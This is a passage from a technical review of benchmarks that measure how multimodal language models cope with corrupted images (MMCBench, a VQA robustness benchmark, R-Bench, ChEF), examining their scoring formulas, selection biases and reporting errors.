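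Ranking the models by this drop gives a very different order. Multimodal-GPT, near the bottom of the main table, lost only 28 points (4.9%), about the same share as CogVLM. Qwen-VL-Chat had the fourth-highest score on random images under light corruption but lost 106 points, the most of any model. The published average partly hides Qwen-VL-Chat's drop, which is more informative about how well its captions hold up as images get worse.

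One weakness of the fall is that it starts from images that are already damaged, as do the losses that Malik and colleagues reported. Another is that the percentages treat zero as the worst possible score, although unrelated captions probably score well above zero. Suppose an unrelated caption scores 300 points (an invented figure). CogVLM's score under light corruption would then be 586 points above that level, and its fall would be 7.7% of those points. For BLIP Base, the figures would be 435 points and 20.7%. The order of the two models would not change, but both percentages would be more than 1.5 times as large as those measured from zero. The no-image baseline addresses the same problem in question answering.

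### Three ranked models chose the hard images

Zhang and colleagues picked the hard images because ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base were unstable on them. All three models are also in the ranking, where this selection puts them at a large disadvantage. Under light corruption, BLIP Base scores 172 points lower on the hard set than on the random one, and ViT-GPT2 and GIT Base each score 152 points lower. No other model has a gap that big. CogVLM scores one point higher on the hard images, and InstructBLIP with Vicuna 7B scores eight points higher.

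Zhang and colleagues cite the lower scores on the hard set as proof that their selection works. The results for heavy corruption largely support this, but under light corruption eight of the 38 model versions score higher on the hard images and a ninth scores the same. The 1,000 most extreme images out of 3 million include many on which three models happened to go wrong together, and a model with a different encoder and different training may not go wrong on the same ones.

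The bias affects the published averages. CogVLM leads BLIP Base by 254.5 points in the published average but by 173.5 on the random images alone. BLIP-2 with OPT 2.7B ranks tenth in the published average but fourth on the random images. BLIP Large and GIT Large may also be at a disadvantage because they are closely related to two of the selecting models, which would exaggerate the advantage of systems with a large language model. The random set is therefore the better basis for comparing models. Leaving the three selecting models out of the ranking, or selecting with models that nobody planned to rank, would have been an easy way to keep the hard set fair. Bench-C, a later benchmark, also selects test items by how corruption affects them.

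### Refusals and honest descriptions of damage

MiniGPT-v2 comes last, and Zhang and colleagues explain in a note that it tends to avoid captioning corrupted images. They don't quote its replies, but if the original were a clean photograph of a harbour, a reply such as "the image is too distorted to describe" would get a low CLIP score because it has little in common with the photograph. A confident caption that put the harbour in the wrong country would score higher. For a user who relies on the caption, a refusal might be more useful if the image really is unreadable, but it is a failure if the damage is slight. MMCBench doesn't count refusals separately, so its table doesn't show whether MiniGPT-v2 mostly refused unreadable images or slightly damaged ones.

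The same rule affects models that do answer. The caption "a collage of scrambled tiles showing parts of a dog" may accurately describe a shuffled picture, but the clean image contains no tiles, so "a dog on a lawn" will probably match the original better. MMCBench rewards captions that describe the original scene despite the corruption and gives no credit for mentioning the corruption. This scoring suits users who want to know what was in front of the camera, but not those who want to assess the quality of the photograph.

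OpenFlamingo with MPT 7B scored low, at 488.25, for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its language model, which had no instruction tuning (further training on following requests) and sometimes failed to follow the request for a caption. Two smaller OpenFlamingo versions scored higher, at 650.00 and 674.25. So two of the three lowest scores largely reflect how the models respond to a request for a caption.

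### Comparing captions with captions

Zhang and colleagues also publish a text-only score, which uses CLIP's text encoder to compare the model's captions of the clean and corrupted versions of each image. The maximum is again 2,900, but unlike on the main score, a model can reach it, by writing the same caption every time. The name "self-consistency" fits this score better than the main one, which doesn't use the model's caption of the clean image.

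It has an obvious flaw, and Zhang and colleagues point it out themselves: a model whose captions are always poor can still be consistent. A program that wrote "a photo of something" for every image would score a perfect 2,900. ViT-GPT2 comes closest to this in practice. On random images under light corruption it scores 2,169 against CogVLM's 2,119, although on the main score it trails CogVLM by 551 to 886. Many other models change places as well:

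| Model | Rank by main score | Rank by text-only score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 1 | 21 |
| ShareGPT4V (Vicuna 7B) | 3 | 20 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 18 | 32 |
| ViT-GPT2 | 37 | 29 |

CogVLM's drop to 21st place doesn't necessarily mean that corruption makes its captions wrong. Two detailed descriptions of the same street can mention different things and both be correct, but the difference still counts as inconsistency in the text-only score. Captions of one short, generic sentence have less room to vary. Qwen-VL-Chat is more worrying because its main score also falls sharply under heavy corruption.

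On this measure, the hard images are harder for every model at both strengths, as one would expect, since Zhang and colleagues selected them by comparing captions with captions. The appendix mistakenly reports that models do considerably better on these images. For the stronger models under light corruption, the wording evidently changes more on the hard images, while the captions fit the originals as well as before. The three models used to select the images again have the largest gaps between the two sets. Under light corruption, the gap is 743 points for BLIP Base and only 26 for CogVLM.

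The 13B versions score 20 to 80 points higher than the 7B versions in all four pairs here. The advantage is small on a scale of 2,900, but it is more consistent than any pattern in the main scores.

Zhang and colleagues address the flaw by publishing both scores, so that readers can check consistency against quality. The two scores show that ViT-GPT2's captions are consistent but match the images badly. They still don't compare each model's captions of corrupted images with its captions of clean ones for how well they match the image. A model can do well on the main score because its captions are good in general, and badly on the text-only score because it rewords them harmlessly. Yet the text-only score already required every model to caption all the clean images. Using CLIP to score those captions against the clean images would have given each model a clean score, and subtracting its score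 under corruption would have given the drop.

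## Five severity levels on everyday questions (the Visual Robustness Benchmark for VQA)

Unlike MMCBench, the Visual Robustness Benchmark for VQA includes scores for clean images, so readers can see how much a model's performance drops under corruption. Its appendix lists every model's error at each severity level, so readers can check the averages. Ishmam and colleagues first posted the paper in 2024 and published it at WACV, a computer-vision conference, in 2025.

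### The images and the six models

The benchmark uses 3,000 images and 16,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2. The questions, such as "What is the cat eating?" or "How many kites are up?", are about everyday scenes. Ishmam and colleagues applied 14 corruptions at five severity levels, producing 210,000 corrupted images. Eleven of the corruptions are on the main ImageNet-C list. The other three are speckle noise, saturation and splatter (which looks like drops of liquid on the picture), and they come from the extra corruptions ImageNet-C provides for tuning. The benchmark omits four from the main list: glass blur, motion blur, frost and fog. Four of its 14 types are noise and only one, snow, is weather, so the average gives noise more weight.

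ViLT, BLIP and VLE are fairly small models trained on VQA. PNP (Plug-and-Play VQA) is a chain of ready-made parts. Only the other two, LLaVA-1.5 with a 7B and a 13B language model, resemble today's multimodal assistants. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Newer suites have replaced the benchmark for testing current models: R-Bench, MLLM-IC, MMD-Bench, Bench-C and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which covers 11 models.

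### VQA accuracy

The benchmark averages VQAv2's usual score over all $N$ questions. With $n_q$ for the number of annotators who gave the same answer as the model to question $q$,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\min\left(\frac{n_q}{3},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose seven people call a bicycle blue, two call it navy and one calls it black. "Blue" scores 1, "navy" scores 2/3, "black" scores 1/3 and "teal" scores 0. If noise changes a model's answer from "blue" to "black", its score falls by 2/3. The error $E = 1 - A$ therefore measures lost credit, which is not quite the share of wrong answers.

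### One loss stated in three ways

LLaVA-7B has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, and by the benchmark's method its average accuracy under corruption is 71.8%. There are three ways to state the loss:

- The accuracy drop is 78.3 − 71.8 = 6.5 percentage points.
- The relative drop is 6.5/78.3 = 8.3%.
- The error rises from 21.7% to 28.2%, and 6.5/21.7 = 30%, so the model makes about 30% more errors.

All three are correct, but "30% more errors" sounds more serious than "8% less accurate". The gap between these two figures widens as models improve. For a model with 95% clean accuracy, the same 6.5-point loss would reduce accuracy by under 7% in relative terms but increase errors by 130%.

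However, the 71.8% includes the clean score as a sixth severity level. The errors in Ishmam and colleagues' appendix reproduce it only when the clean score is counted, and the same is true of the other models. For example, ViLT's published accuracy under shot noise is 57.6%, but its average over severities 1 to 5 is 54.9%. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's list of symbols defines the levels as 1 to 5. It makes every published accuracy drop one sixth too small. Without the clean level, LLaVA-7B averages 70.5%, a drop of 7.8 points (10.0% in relative terms), and makes 36% more errors than on clean images.

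The next table shows both versions of the relative drop for each model. The last column is the benchmark's combined score, the Visual Robustness Error (VRE), where lower is better. All averages and VRE values here come from the error rates in the appendix.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average, severities 1–5 (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | Relative drop with clean level included | VRE |
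|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3 | 64.6 | 6.7 | 9.4% | 7.8% | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-7B | 78.3 | 70.5 | 7.8 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 0.26 |
| BLIP | 78.2 | 69.5 | 8.7 | 11.1% | 9.2% | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-13B | 79.8 | 71.1 | 8.7 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| VLE | 77.1 | 67.7 | 9.4 | 12.2% | 10.2% | 0.32 |
| PNP | 64.8 | 40.5 | 24.3 | 37.4% | 31.2% | 0.71 |

Apart from PNP, the models lose similar amounts of accuracy under corruption. Having a large language model doesn't seem to help much, since LLaVA-7B loses a little less than BLIP and a little more than ViLT. A larger language model doesn't seem to help much either. LLaVA-13B leads LLaVA-7B by 1.5 points on clean images but by only 0.6 points on corrupted ones. With 16,000 questions, the sampling error on a single accuracy figure is about 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the 0.6-point gap could be due to chance. MMCBench's pairs of 7B and 13B models were similarly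 close.

Ishmam and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, because ViLT is the smallest of the four older models and has the best VRE. The LLaVA pair is better evidence for this conclusion, since the four older models also differ in design and training.

### The most and least harmful corruptions

The relative drop, averaged over the six models and with the clean level included, is 23.6% for shot noise, 22.1% for zoom blur and 6.6% for brightness. PNP accounts for most of the brightness drop, losing 29% while the other five models lose about 2% on average.

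The following table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points for LLaVA-7B and PNP.

| Corruption | LLaVA-7B, severity 1 | LLaVA-7B, severity 5 | LLaVA-7B, average of 1–5 | PNP, severity 1 | PNP, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 8.1 | 32.5 | 18.9 | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| Zoom blur | 8.4 | 23.5 | 16.0 | 25.1 | 29.0 |
| Snow | 7.9 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Impulse noise | 4.5 | 19.0 | 10.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
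| Defocus blur | 5.8 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.9 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Speckle noise | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 24.9 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 18.0 | 6.8 | 22.4 | 28.6 |
| Splatter | 1.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 25.6 |
| Saturation | 1.4 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 22.4 | 25.8 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.8 | 13.2 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Brightness | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 21.8 | 23.6 |
| Pixelation | 0.0 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
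| JPEG compression | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 23.8 |

Shot noise and zoom blur cause nearly a third of LLaVA-7B's total loss, while brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression have little effect below the highest severity level. This agrees with *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic visual abilities, which describes such models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training images include many of them. The study therefore concentrates its tests on noise, blur and snow. Web pictures are compressed far more often than they are blurred by zooming, so LLaVA-7B's results fit that explanation, but they don't test it.

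The average also doesn't show how unevenly the drop grows with severity. Under contrast loss, LLaVA-7B drops by 3.2 points at severity 3, 9.8 at severity 4 and 18.0 at severity 5. For slightly washed-out pictures, the lower levels are a better guide than the 6.8-point average. For all six models and all 14 corruptions, the error never falls as severity increases, a pattern that *VLM-RobustBench* doesn't assume.

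Question answering was much less sensitive to corruption than captioning, as in the CLIP-BART tests by Chen and colleagues. Under zoom blur, BLIP lost 24% of its VQA accuracy over the five levels, compared with 66% of its CIDEr captioning score in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. For pixelation, the losses were 7% and 49%. The two groups used different versions of BLIP and may have applied the corruptions at different image sizes, but the task and the metric probably explain most of the gap, since a pixelated image can still show enough to answer a question like "Is this a cat?"

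### Whether shot noise was simply set stronger

Ishmam and colleagues call shot noise and zoom blur the strongest corruptions. Shot noise's ranking probably reflects the settings used for it more than the type of noise.

To add shot noise to a colour value $x$ between 0 and 1, the program draws a random count with mean $cx$ from a Poisson distribution and divides it by $c$. The standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so a smaller $c$ means more noise, and bright areas get more of it than dark ones. The settings for large images in YAMLE's copy of the ImageNet-C code make the two noises easy to compare at mid-grey, where $x = 0.5$:

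| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Shot noise, standard deviation at mid-grey | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-7B's error under Gaussian noise (%) | 24.6 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-7B's error under shot noise (%) | 29.8 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 45.3 | 54.2 |

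The standard deviations are from before clipping. With these settings, shot noise is only 7 to 22% stronger than Gaussian noise at mid-grey, and it is weaker in dark areas. Yet it lowers LLaVA-7B's accuracy by more than twice as much. For all six models, Gaussian noise at severity 5 lowers accuracy less than shot noise at severity 3.

Qiu and colleagues used the ImageNet-C parameters and found no such gap. Shot noise lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by 22% and Gaussian noise by 25%. So the benchmark's shot noise was probably stronger than in ImageNet-C, or its Gaussian noise weaker. Ishmam and colleagues give ImageNet-C and imgaug as the sources of their settings, but the appendix doesn't list the values, so this is an inference. Without a comparison of the two noises at equal strength, the benchmark isn't evidence that shot noise is especially hard for these models.

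### What kind of question suffers

Ishmam and colleagues also break accuracy down by how the question begins. They don't report accuracy on uncorrupted images for these groups, but the brightness corruption lowers most models' accuracy so little that scores under it can serve as a rough substitute.

| Question begins with | Brightness | Saturation | Zoom blur | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this" | 84.3% | 83.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
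| "What is" | 48.9% | 46.5% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| "How many" | 56.1% | 49.9% | 35.0% | 39.8% |
| "What color is" | 71.8% | 59.7% | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Accuracy on "Is this" questions falls by 13% from brightness to zoom blur, while accuracy on "What is" and "How many" questions falls by almost 40%. A model can still get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing, even without seeing the picture. These questions are common in VQAv2, so the average drop over all questions understates the drop when a user asks what something is. The benchmark doesn't test models without images, which would have measured the effect of guessing.

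Changes in saturation hurt performance on colour questions more than zoom blur does, although saturation is one of the milder corruptions elsewhere. Some of these errors may be reasonable descriptions of the corrupted image. In the ImageNet-C code, severities 1 and 2 reduce saturation to 30% and 10% of its original value, and only the higher levels increase it. If the benchmark uses the same values, a picture at severity 2 is nearly grey, and a model that calls a faded blue bicycle grey is marked wrong because the label is still "blue".

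Ishmam and colleagues left fully greyscale pictures out of their results because the colour labels would no longer be right. They found that ViLT often named the original colour anyway, apparently by guessing from the object's shape. They also concede that strong corruption makes some questions unanswerable even for people. They think this is rare, but they report no human test, and relabelling the images would be expensive. One of their sample errors is the answer "cloudy" to "What is the weather like?", where the label is "sunny". If the corruption was artificial snow, "cloudy" is arguably the better answer.

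### PNP's suspicious loss

PNP answers a question by captioning the image and passing the captions to a language model that reads only text. Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, chose this design so that no part would need further training. Ishmam and colleagues attribute its 31% relative drop to the parts that process the image. The captioner misdescribes the damaged picture, and the language model can't detect the error. Ishmam and colleagues caution that one such system can't represent all systems without VQA training.

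PNP loses between 21.8 and 25.1 points at severity 1, whatever the corruption. It loses 22 points when an image becomes very slightly brighter, while the other five models lose at most one. Its average error then rises by only 3.8 points between severities 1 and 5, compared with 11.0 for LLaVA-7B. A fragile captioner is a plausible explanation for errors on heavily blurred images, but its errors should increase more with severity and differ more between mild brightening and zoom blur. The captioner is also a BLIP model, and BLIP itself loses only 1.0 point from the mildest brightening.

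More likely, something other than the images differed between the clean and corrupted runs, such as the prompt, the size of the language model or the way of matching answers, though the paper doesn't settle this. The clean score may be a clue. Tiong and colleagues report that PNP with 11 billion parameters beat Flamingo by 8.5 points on VQAv2. Flamingo scored 56.3% without task-specific training, which puts PNP at 64.8%, exactly the clean accuracy in the benchmark. But Ishmam and colleagues list PNP at 223 million parameters, which presumably counts only the language model, since they list BLIP at 385 million. If the clean score comes from the larger version and the corrupted scores from the smaller one, part of the 22-point fall is the difference between the two models. The match may also be a coincidence. Running the same setup on the 3,000 clean images would show which explanation is right.

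If the clean score is wrong, so is PNP's relative drop, and the safest course is to leave PNP out of any average.

### The five error measures

For each model and each corruption, Ishmam and colleagues summarise the errors $E_0$ (clean) to $E_5$ in five ways. The last two columns of the table give the results for LLaVA-7B.

| Measure | Definition | Shot noise | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
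| First-drop | $(E_1 - E_0)/E_0$ | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| Range of error | $(\max E - \min E)/\min E$ | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| Error rate | slope of the best-fitting line through $E_0, \dots, E_5$ | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Average error | mean of $E_0, \dots, E_5$ | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Average difference | mean of $E_1, \dots, E_5$, minus $E_0$ | 0.19 | 0.015 |

For levels 0 to 5, the slope works out as

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{5}(l - 2.5)\,E_l}{17.5}$$

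and LLaVA-7B's value of 0.061 means that each further level of shot noise adds about 6 points of error. The name "error rate" is unfortunate, since most people would take it to mean the share of wrong answers.

First-drop suits a camera that is occasionally a bit out of focus, while the slope and the range suit conditions that steadily get worse. The measures overlap a great deal, though. If the error rose in a straight line by $s$ per level, first-drop would be $s/E_0$, the range $5s/E_0$, the slope $s$ and the average difference $3s$. Four of the five measures would then mainly reflect how fast the error rises, and only the average error would depend much on the model's overall accuracy.

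### The Visual Robustness Error

The VRE combines the five into one number. Slopes are much smaller than ranges, so Ishmam and colleagues first rescale each measure $M$ to lie between 0 and 1:

$$M_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{M - M_{\min}}{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of that measure among all the models and corruptions in the test. They then average each scaled measure over the 14 corruptions and add up the results with weights that sum to 1:

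$$\mathrm{VRE} = \sum_{M} W_M\, \overline{M}_{\text{scaled}}$$

By default every weight is 0.2, but users can choose others. Ishmam and colleagues had objected that mCE depends on a reference model. The VRE has a worse problem, because it depends on every model in the table and so can change whenever someone adds one. A version of their results with only the four older models gives ViLT a VRE of 0.221. Adding the two LLaVA models raises it to about 0.230, and then leaving out PNP raises it to about 0.285, though ViLT's answers are the same each time. Leaving out PNP also raises LLaVA-7B's VRE from 0.257 to 0.296, so ViLT's lead over it shrinks from 0.027 to 0.011. VRE values from two different papers, or from two versions of this one, are therefore not comparable.

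ViLT's rank as the most robust model depends on the default weights. With a weight of 0.6 on the average error and 0.1 on each of the other measures, LLaVA-7B comes first and ViLT fifth. Ishmam and colleagues found a similar switch in the four-model version, with BLIP taking first place.

ViLT also benefits from its higher error on clean images. First-drop and the range divide by the clean error or the lowest error, so the same loss of accuracy gives a smaller ratio for a model that starts with more errors. If ViLT and LLaVA-7B both lost 5 points at severity 1, first-drop would be 0.17 for ViLT and 0.23 for LLaVA-7B. Dividing by the clean error penalises the more accurate model here, although Ishmam and colleagues argue in the appendix that it removes the influence of clean accuracy.

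ViLT's plain accuracy drop is slightly smaller than LLaVA-7B's, 6.7 points against 7.8, so the formula isn't the only reason it ranks first. But LLaVA-7B is more accurate under all 14 corruptions at all five severity levels, which makes it the better choice of the two for blurred or noisy photographs.

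## Corruptions ordered from camera to model (R-Bench)

A photograph can be damaged at many points before a model receives it. The subject may move, the lens may fog up, the phone may compress the file, or the network may lose part of it. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) orders 33 corruptions by where they occur between camera and model, and tests 20 multimodal language models on them. Sixteen were open models of about 7 billion parameters, and the other four were the proprietary GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Researchers have since used R-Bench to test models they trained to withstand corruption.

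### Seven steps, seven groups

| Step | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | motion blur, bright light, darkness, an obstacle in front of the subject |
| 2. Camera | lens blur, low resolution, an obstacle on the lens, camera shake |
| 3. Analog-to-digital conversion | white, colour, impulse and multiplicative noise, clock jitter |
| 4. Source encoding | colour and greyscale quantization, JPEG, JPEG2000, WebP |
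| 5. Channel transmission | blocks of the image swapped, repeated, lost or filled in from their surroundings |
| 6. Receiver decoding | two kinds of saturation error, three kinds of brightness error |
| 7. Enhancement | Gaussian filter, colour diffusion, colour shift, neural-network denoising, changes of sharpness and contrast |

Li and colleagues also sort the same 33 corruptions by appearance, into blur (3 types), luminance (3), chrominance (7), spatial (7), noise (5), compression (3) and "wild" (5). The blur group combines motion blur from step 1, lens blur from step 2 and the Gaussian filter from step 7. Unlike the other groups, "wild" is defined by how the images came about rather than how they look, and it contains bright light, darkness, camera shake and the two obstacles.

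R-Bench is only partly a synthetic benchmark. It simulates the damage in Matlab for steps 3 to 7 but uses real photographs for the first two. To take them, the team mounted a camera on a small wheeled robot and drove it through rooms, streets and garages. After the robot took a clean picture, the team immediately blocked the lens or shook the camera and took a second picture of the same scene. They discarded pairs that looked too similar.

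### The questions and the severity levels

R-Bench has 1,485 questions, 495 each for multiple choice, open VQA and captioning. The paper's abstract gives a total of 2,970, twice as many, presumably because each question comes with a clean and a corrupted image. The clean pictures come from seven existing datasets and from the robot. Experts kept only natural photographs, and three automatic quality models filtered out any that were already degraded. The experts kept an existing question if they could answer it correctly and rewrote it if they could not. VQA answers run to at most 10 words and captions to about 40.

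ImageNet-C defines a severity level by software parameters, while R-Bench defines it by the effect on people:

- Low: people can just notice a difference from the original.
- Mid: the difference is obvious, but people still understand the picture.
- High: the damage is severe enough to mislead people, for example about how many persons are present.

This puts a blur and a colour error on a common scale for human viewers, but not necessarily for models. *Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a later project with the same first author, also matched 30 corruptions by eye at five strengths, then measured how much they changed the outputs of 30 vision models. At the lowest strength, the models' agreement with their own outputs on clean images was 4.50 out of 5 for one kind of saturation change and 2.86 for lens blur. Corruptions that look equally strong to people can evidently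 harm models to very different degrees.

Each R-Bench question appears at only one severity level, so the low, mid and high scores come from different questions. This follows from the multiple-choice percentages, which are all whole numbers divided by 170, 161 or 164, and these denominators add up to 495. With about 165 questions per level, the sampling error on one model's multiple-choice score is nearly 4 points. Each corruption has an average of only 15 questions per task.

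### Absolute and relative robustness

Li and colleagues score each model in two ways. Absolute robustness compares the model's answer about the distorted image with the correct answer:

$$R_a = \text{Score}\big(GT,\ M(I_{\text{dis}})\big)$$

Here $GT$ is the correct answer, $M$ the model and $I_{\text{dis}}$ the distorted image. Relative robustness also uses the clean image $I_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R_r = \text{Score}\big(GT,\ M(I_{\text{ref}})\big)\cdot \text{Score}\big(M(I_{\text{ref}}),\ M(I_{\text{dis}})\big)$$

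The first factor is the quality of the clean answer, and the second is how closely it agrees with the answer to the corrupted image. Multiplying them fixes the flaw in MMCBench's text-only score, because a wrong clean answer scores zero even if the model repeats it exactly.

In multiple choice, each factor is 0 or 1, so $R_r$ averages out to the share of questions that a model gets right both times. Take two invented models and 100 questions:

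| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both images | 50 | 60 |
| Right only on the clean image | 25 | 10 |
| Right only on the distorted image | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong on both | 5 | 25 |
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Absolute robustness | 70% | 65% |
| Relative robustness | 50% | 60% |

Model A scores higher on absolute robustness and model B on relative robustness. Accuracy drops by 5 points for both, but corruption changed whether the answer was correct on 45 questions for model A and only 15 for model B. Model A answered 20 questions correctly only when the image was corrupted, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

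Relative robustness can't exceed clean accuracy, so it partly reflects general ability, and a model with a higher score can have a larger relative drop in accuracy. A model that gets 50% right and never changes an answer scores 50%. One that falls from 90% to 60% loses a third of its accuracy but scores 60% if every correct answer on the distorted images was also correct on the clean ones.

In captioning and open VQA, a language model from the GPT family scores each answer from 0 to 1 for completeness, precision and relevance, repeating the scoring five times to reduce random variation. In these two tasks, the second factor also penalises harmless rewording, as MMCBench's text-only score did.

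### Scores by model, task and severity

These are seven of the 20 models, with scores multiplied by 100:

| Model | Absolute | Rank | Relative | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 1 | 49.1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 2 | 43.0 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 57.1 | 3 | 42.2 | 6 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 56.4 | 4 | 44.0 | 2 |
| Gemini Flash | 55.0 | 6 | 40.2 | 10 |
| MiniCPM | 54.1 | 8 | 36.8 | 17 |
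| mPLUG-Owl3 | 53.1 | 11 | 43.6 | 3 |

GPT-4o leads in both absolute and relative robustness. The order of the other models depends on the measure. For example, mPLUG-Owl3 trails Gemini Pro by 4 points in absolute robustness but leads it by 1.4 in relative robustness. The official ranking uses the average of the two, which puts InternLM-XComposer2 and GPT-4 Turbo practically tied for second place.

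Averaging the absolute scores over all 20 models gives the effect of task and severity:

| Task | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, as printed | 63.1 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| Multiple choice, columns corrected | 62.1 | 61.5 | 57.0 |
| Open VQA | 59.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| Captioning | 38.5 | 37.7 | 36.1 |

The second row corrects for six models that seem to have two of their multiple-choice scores swapped. The other models' scores show that the mid level had 161 questions and the high level 164, but GPT-4o's 77.4% at the mid level, for example, is 127 out of 164, and its 73.9% at the high level is 119 out of 161. As printed, 14 of the 20 models get steadily worse from low to high, but only eight do once the six pairs are switched back.

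Li and colleagues conclude that higher levels of corruption lower scores. The averages support this, but the effect is small, at 1.3 points in open VQA. They also note that some models improve as corruption increases. ShareGPT4V's VQA score, for example, rises from 62.3 at the low level to 64.7 at the high level. They suggest that certain corruptions may help a model extract features. A simpler explanation is that the questions at the high level happened to be easier for it. Asking the same questions at all three levels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

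Li and colleagues also infer from the lower captioning scores that corruption does more harm as answers get longer. But R-Bench's tables don't include scores on clean images, and a 40-word caption is harder to get full marks for even without corruption. People scored only 42.5 in captioning.

### GPT-4o against people

Five people took the same test after looking at examples of all 33 distortions. For each result, Li and colleagues left out the best and the worst participant and averaged the rest. People beat GPT-4o in multiple choice (90.9 to 73.5) and narrowly in captioning (42.5 to 41.4), and GPT-4o did better in open VQA (71.2 to 67.8). Li and colleagues put the last result down to the open questions, to which people gave different answers. (GPT-4o's 73.5 doesn't match the main results, where its multiple-choice average is 77.7, so the gap may be about 13 points and not 17.)

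People scored 67.1 at the low severity level, 67.0 at mid and 67.2 at high, even though the high level is supposed to mislead people. Either the images are milder than the definition implies, or the damage often misses the part that the question is about. On the same questions, GPT-4o fell from 64.4 to 61.5 to 60.4. People's steady scores suggest that the questions were about equally hard at each level, so the comparison is better evidence of an effect of severity than the models' scores alone.

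The results by step are as follows:

| Step | GPT-4o | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 57.8 | 62.5 | 4.7 |
| Camera | 57.2 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Analog-to-digital conversion | 61.4 | 67.5 | 6.1 |
| Source encoding | 65.6 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| Channel transmission | 65.7 | 71.3 | 5.6 |
| Receiver decoding | 62.0 | 70.8 | 8.8 |
| Enhancement | 63.4 | 69.2 | 5.8 |

Most models score lowest in the first two steps, and so do people. Li and colleagues think the models had seen compressed and partly masked pictures in training but few with real-world damage, and they urge developers to collect more pictures with such damage. But GPT-4o trails people by less in these two steps than in most of the others, and the robot's pictures came with newly written questions, which may be harder. The grouping by appearance supports their explanation better, because GPT-4o trails people by 9.6 points on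 the five "wild" corruptions, more than in any other group or step.

### One corruption or several

A photo taken in a dark room is usually noisy too, and the phone compresses it before sending it. R-Bench's seven steps describe this kind of sequence, but each of its images has only one corruption. The robot team was careful to make the second photograph differ from the first only in the intended corruption.

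Testing one corruption at a time shows which one caused a mistake and keeps the number of tests manageable. Picking one corruption from each of R-Bench's seven steps would give 48,000 possible chains, or about 105 million with three severity levels at every step. The order of the corruptions also affects the resulting image. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 (severity 4 in ImageNet-C) comes before a blur that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, the blur reduces the noise to about $0.26/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.09$, close to severity 1. If the blur comes first, the noise stays at 0.26.

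Testing one corruption at a time can miss failures, because real pictures rarely have just one, and a model might cope with darkness or compression alone but not with both together. *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing several abilities of multimodal language models, combines corruptions in its robustness test. It applies one image corruption after another, at random severity, taking one from each of several groups (noise, blur, weather, digital changes and ordinary data augmentation). It also changes characters, words or sentences in the question and reorders the answer options. This is closer to difficult conditions in real use, but a wrong answer could come from any of the image corruptions or from the altered text.

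ChEF's questions come from MMBench and ScienceQA, two multiple-choice datasets. Since guessing alone gets some of these right, Shi and colleagues score only the accuracy above random guessing:

$$\text{RRM} = \frac{A_c - A_{\text{rand}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{rand}}}$$

RRM stands for Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice, and $A_{\text{rand}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. InstructBLIP's clean accuracy on ScienceQA was 55.2%, and guessing gets 35.8%. If corruption lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy to 50% (an invented figure), the relative drop would be 9%, but RRM would be 14.2/19.4 = 73%, so the model would have lost 27% of its margin over guessing.

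The RRM formula fails for models that score near chance. Kosmos-2 scored 34.6% on clean ScienceQA questions, 1.2 points below chance. If corruption lowered its accuracy by another 1.2 points, its RRM would be (−2.4)/(−1.2) = 200%, which would wrongly suggest that it is extremely robust. Chance is also a lower baseline than accuracy without the image.

### Blurred pictures with mistyped questions

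ChEF doesn't show whether its combined damage is worse than the sum of its parts, since that requires testing the parts separately on the same questions. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, did this for pairs of one image change and one question change. They used five of each kind:

- Image: blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, brightness, contrast.
- Question: typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters confused as by text-recognition software, spacing and punctuation, upper and lower case.

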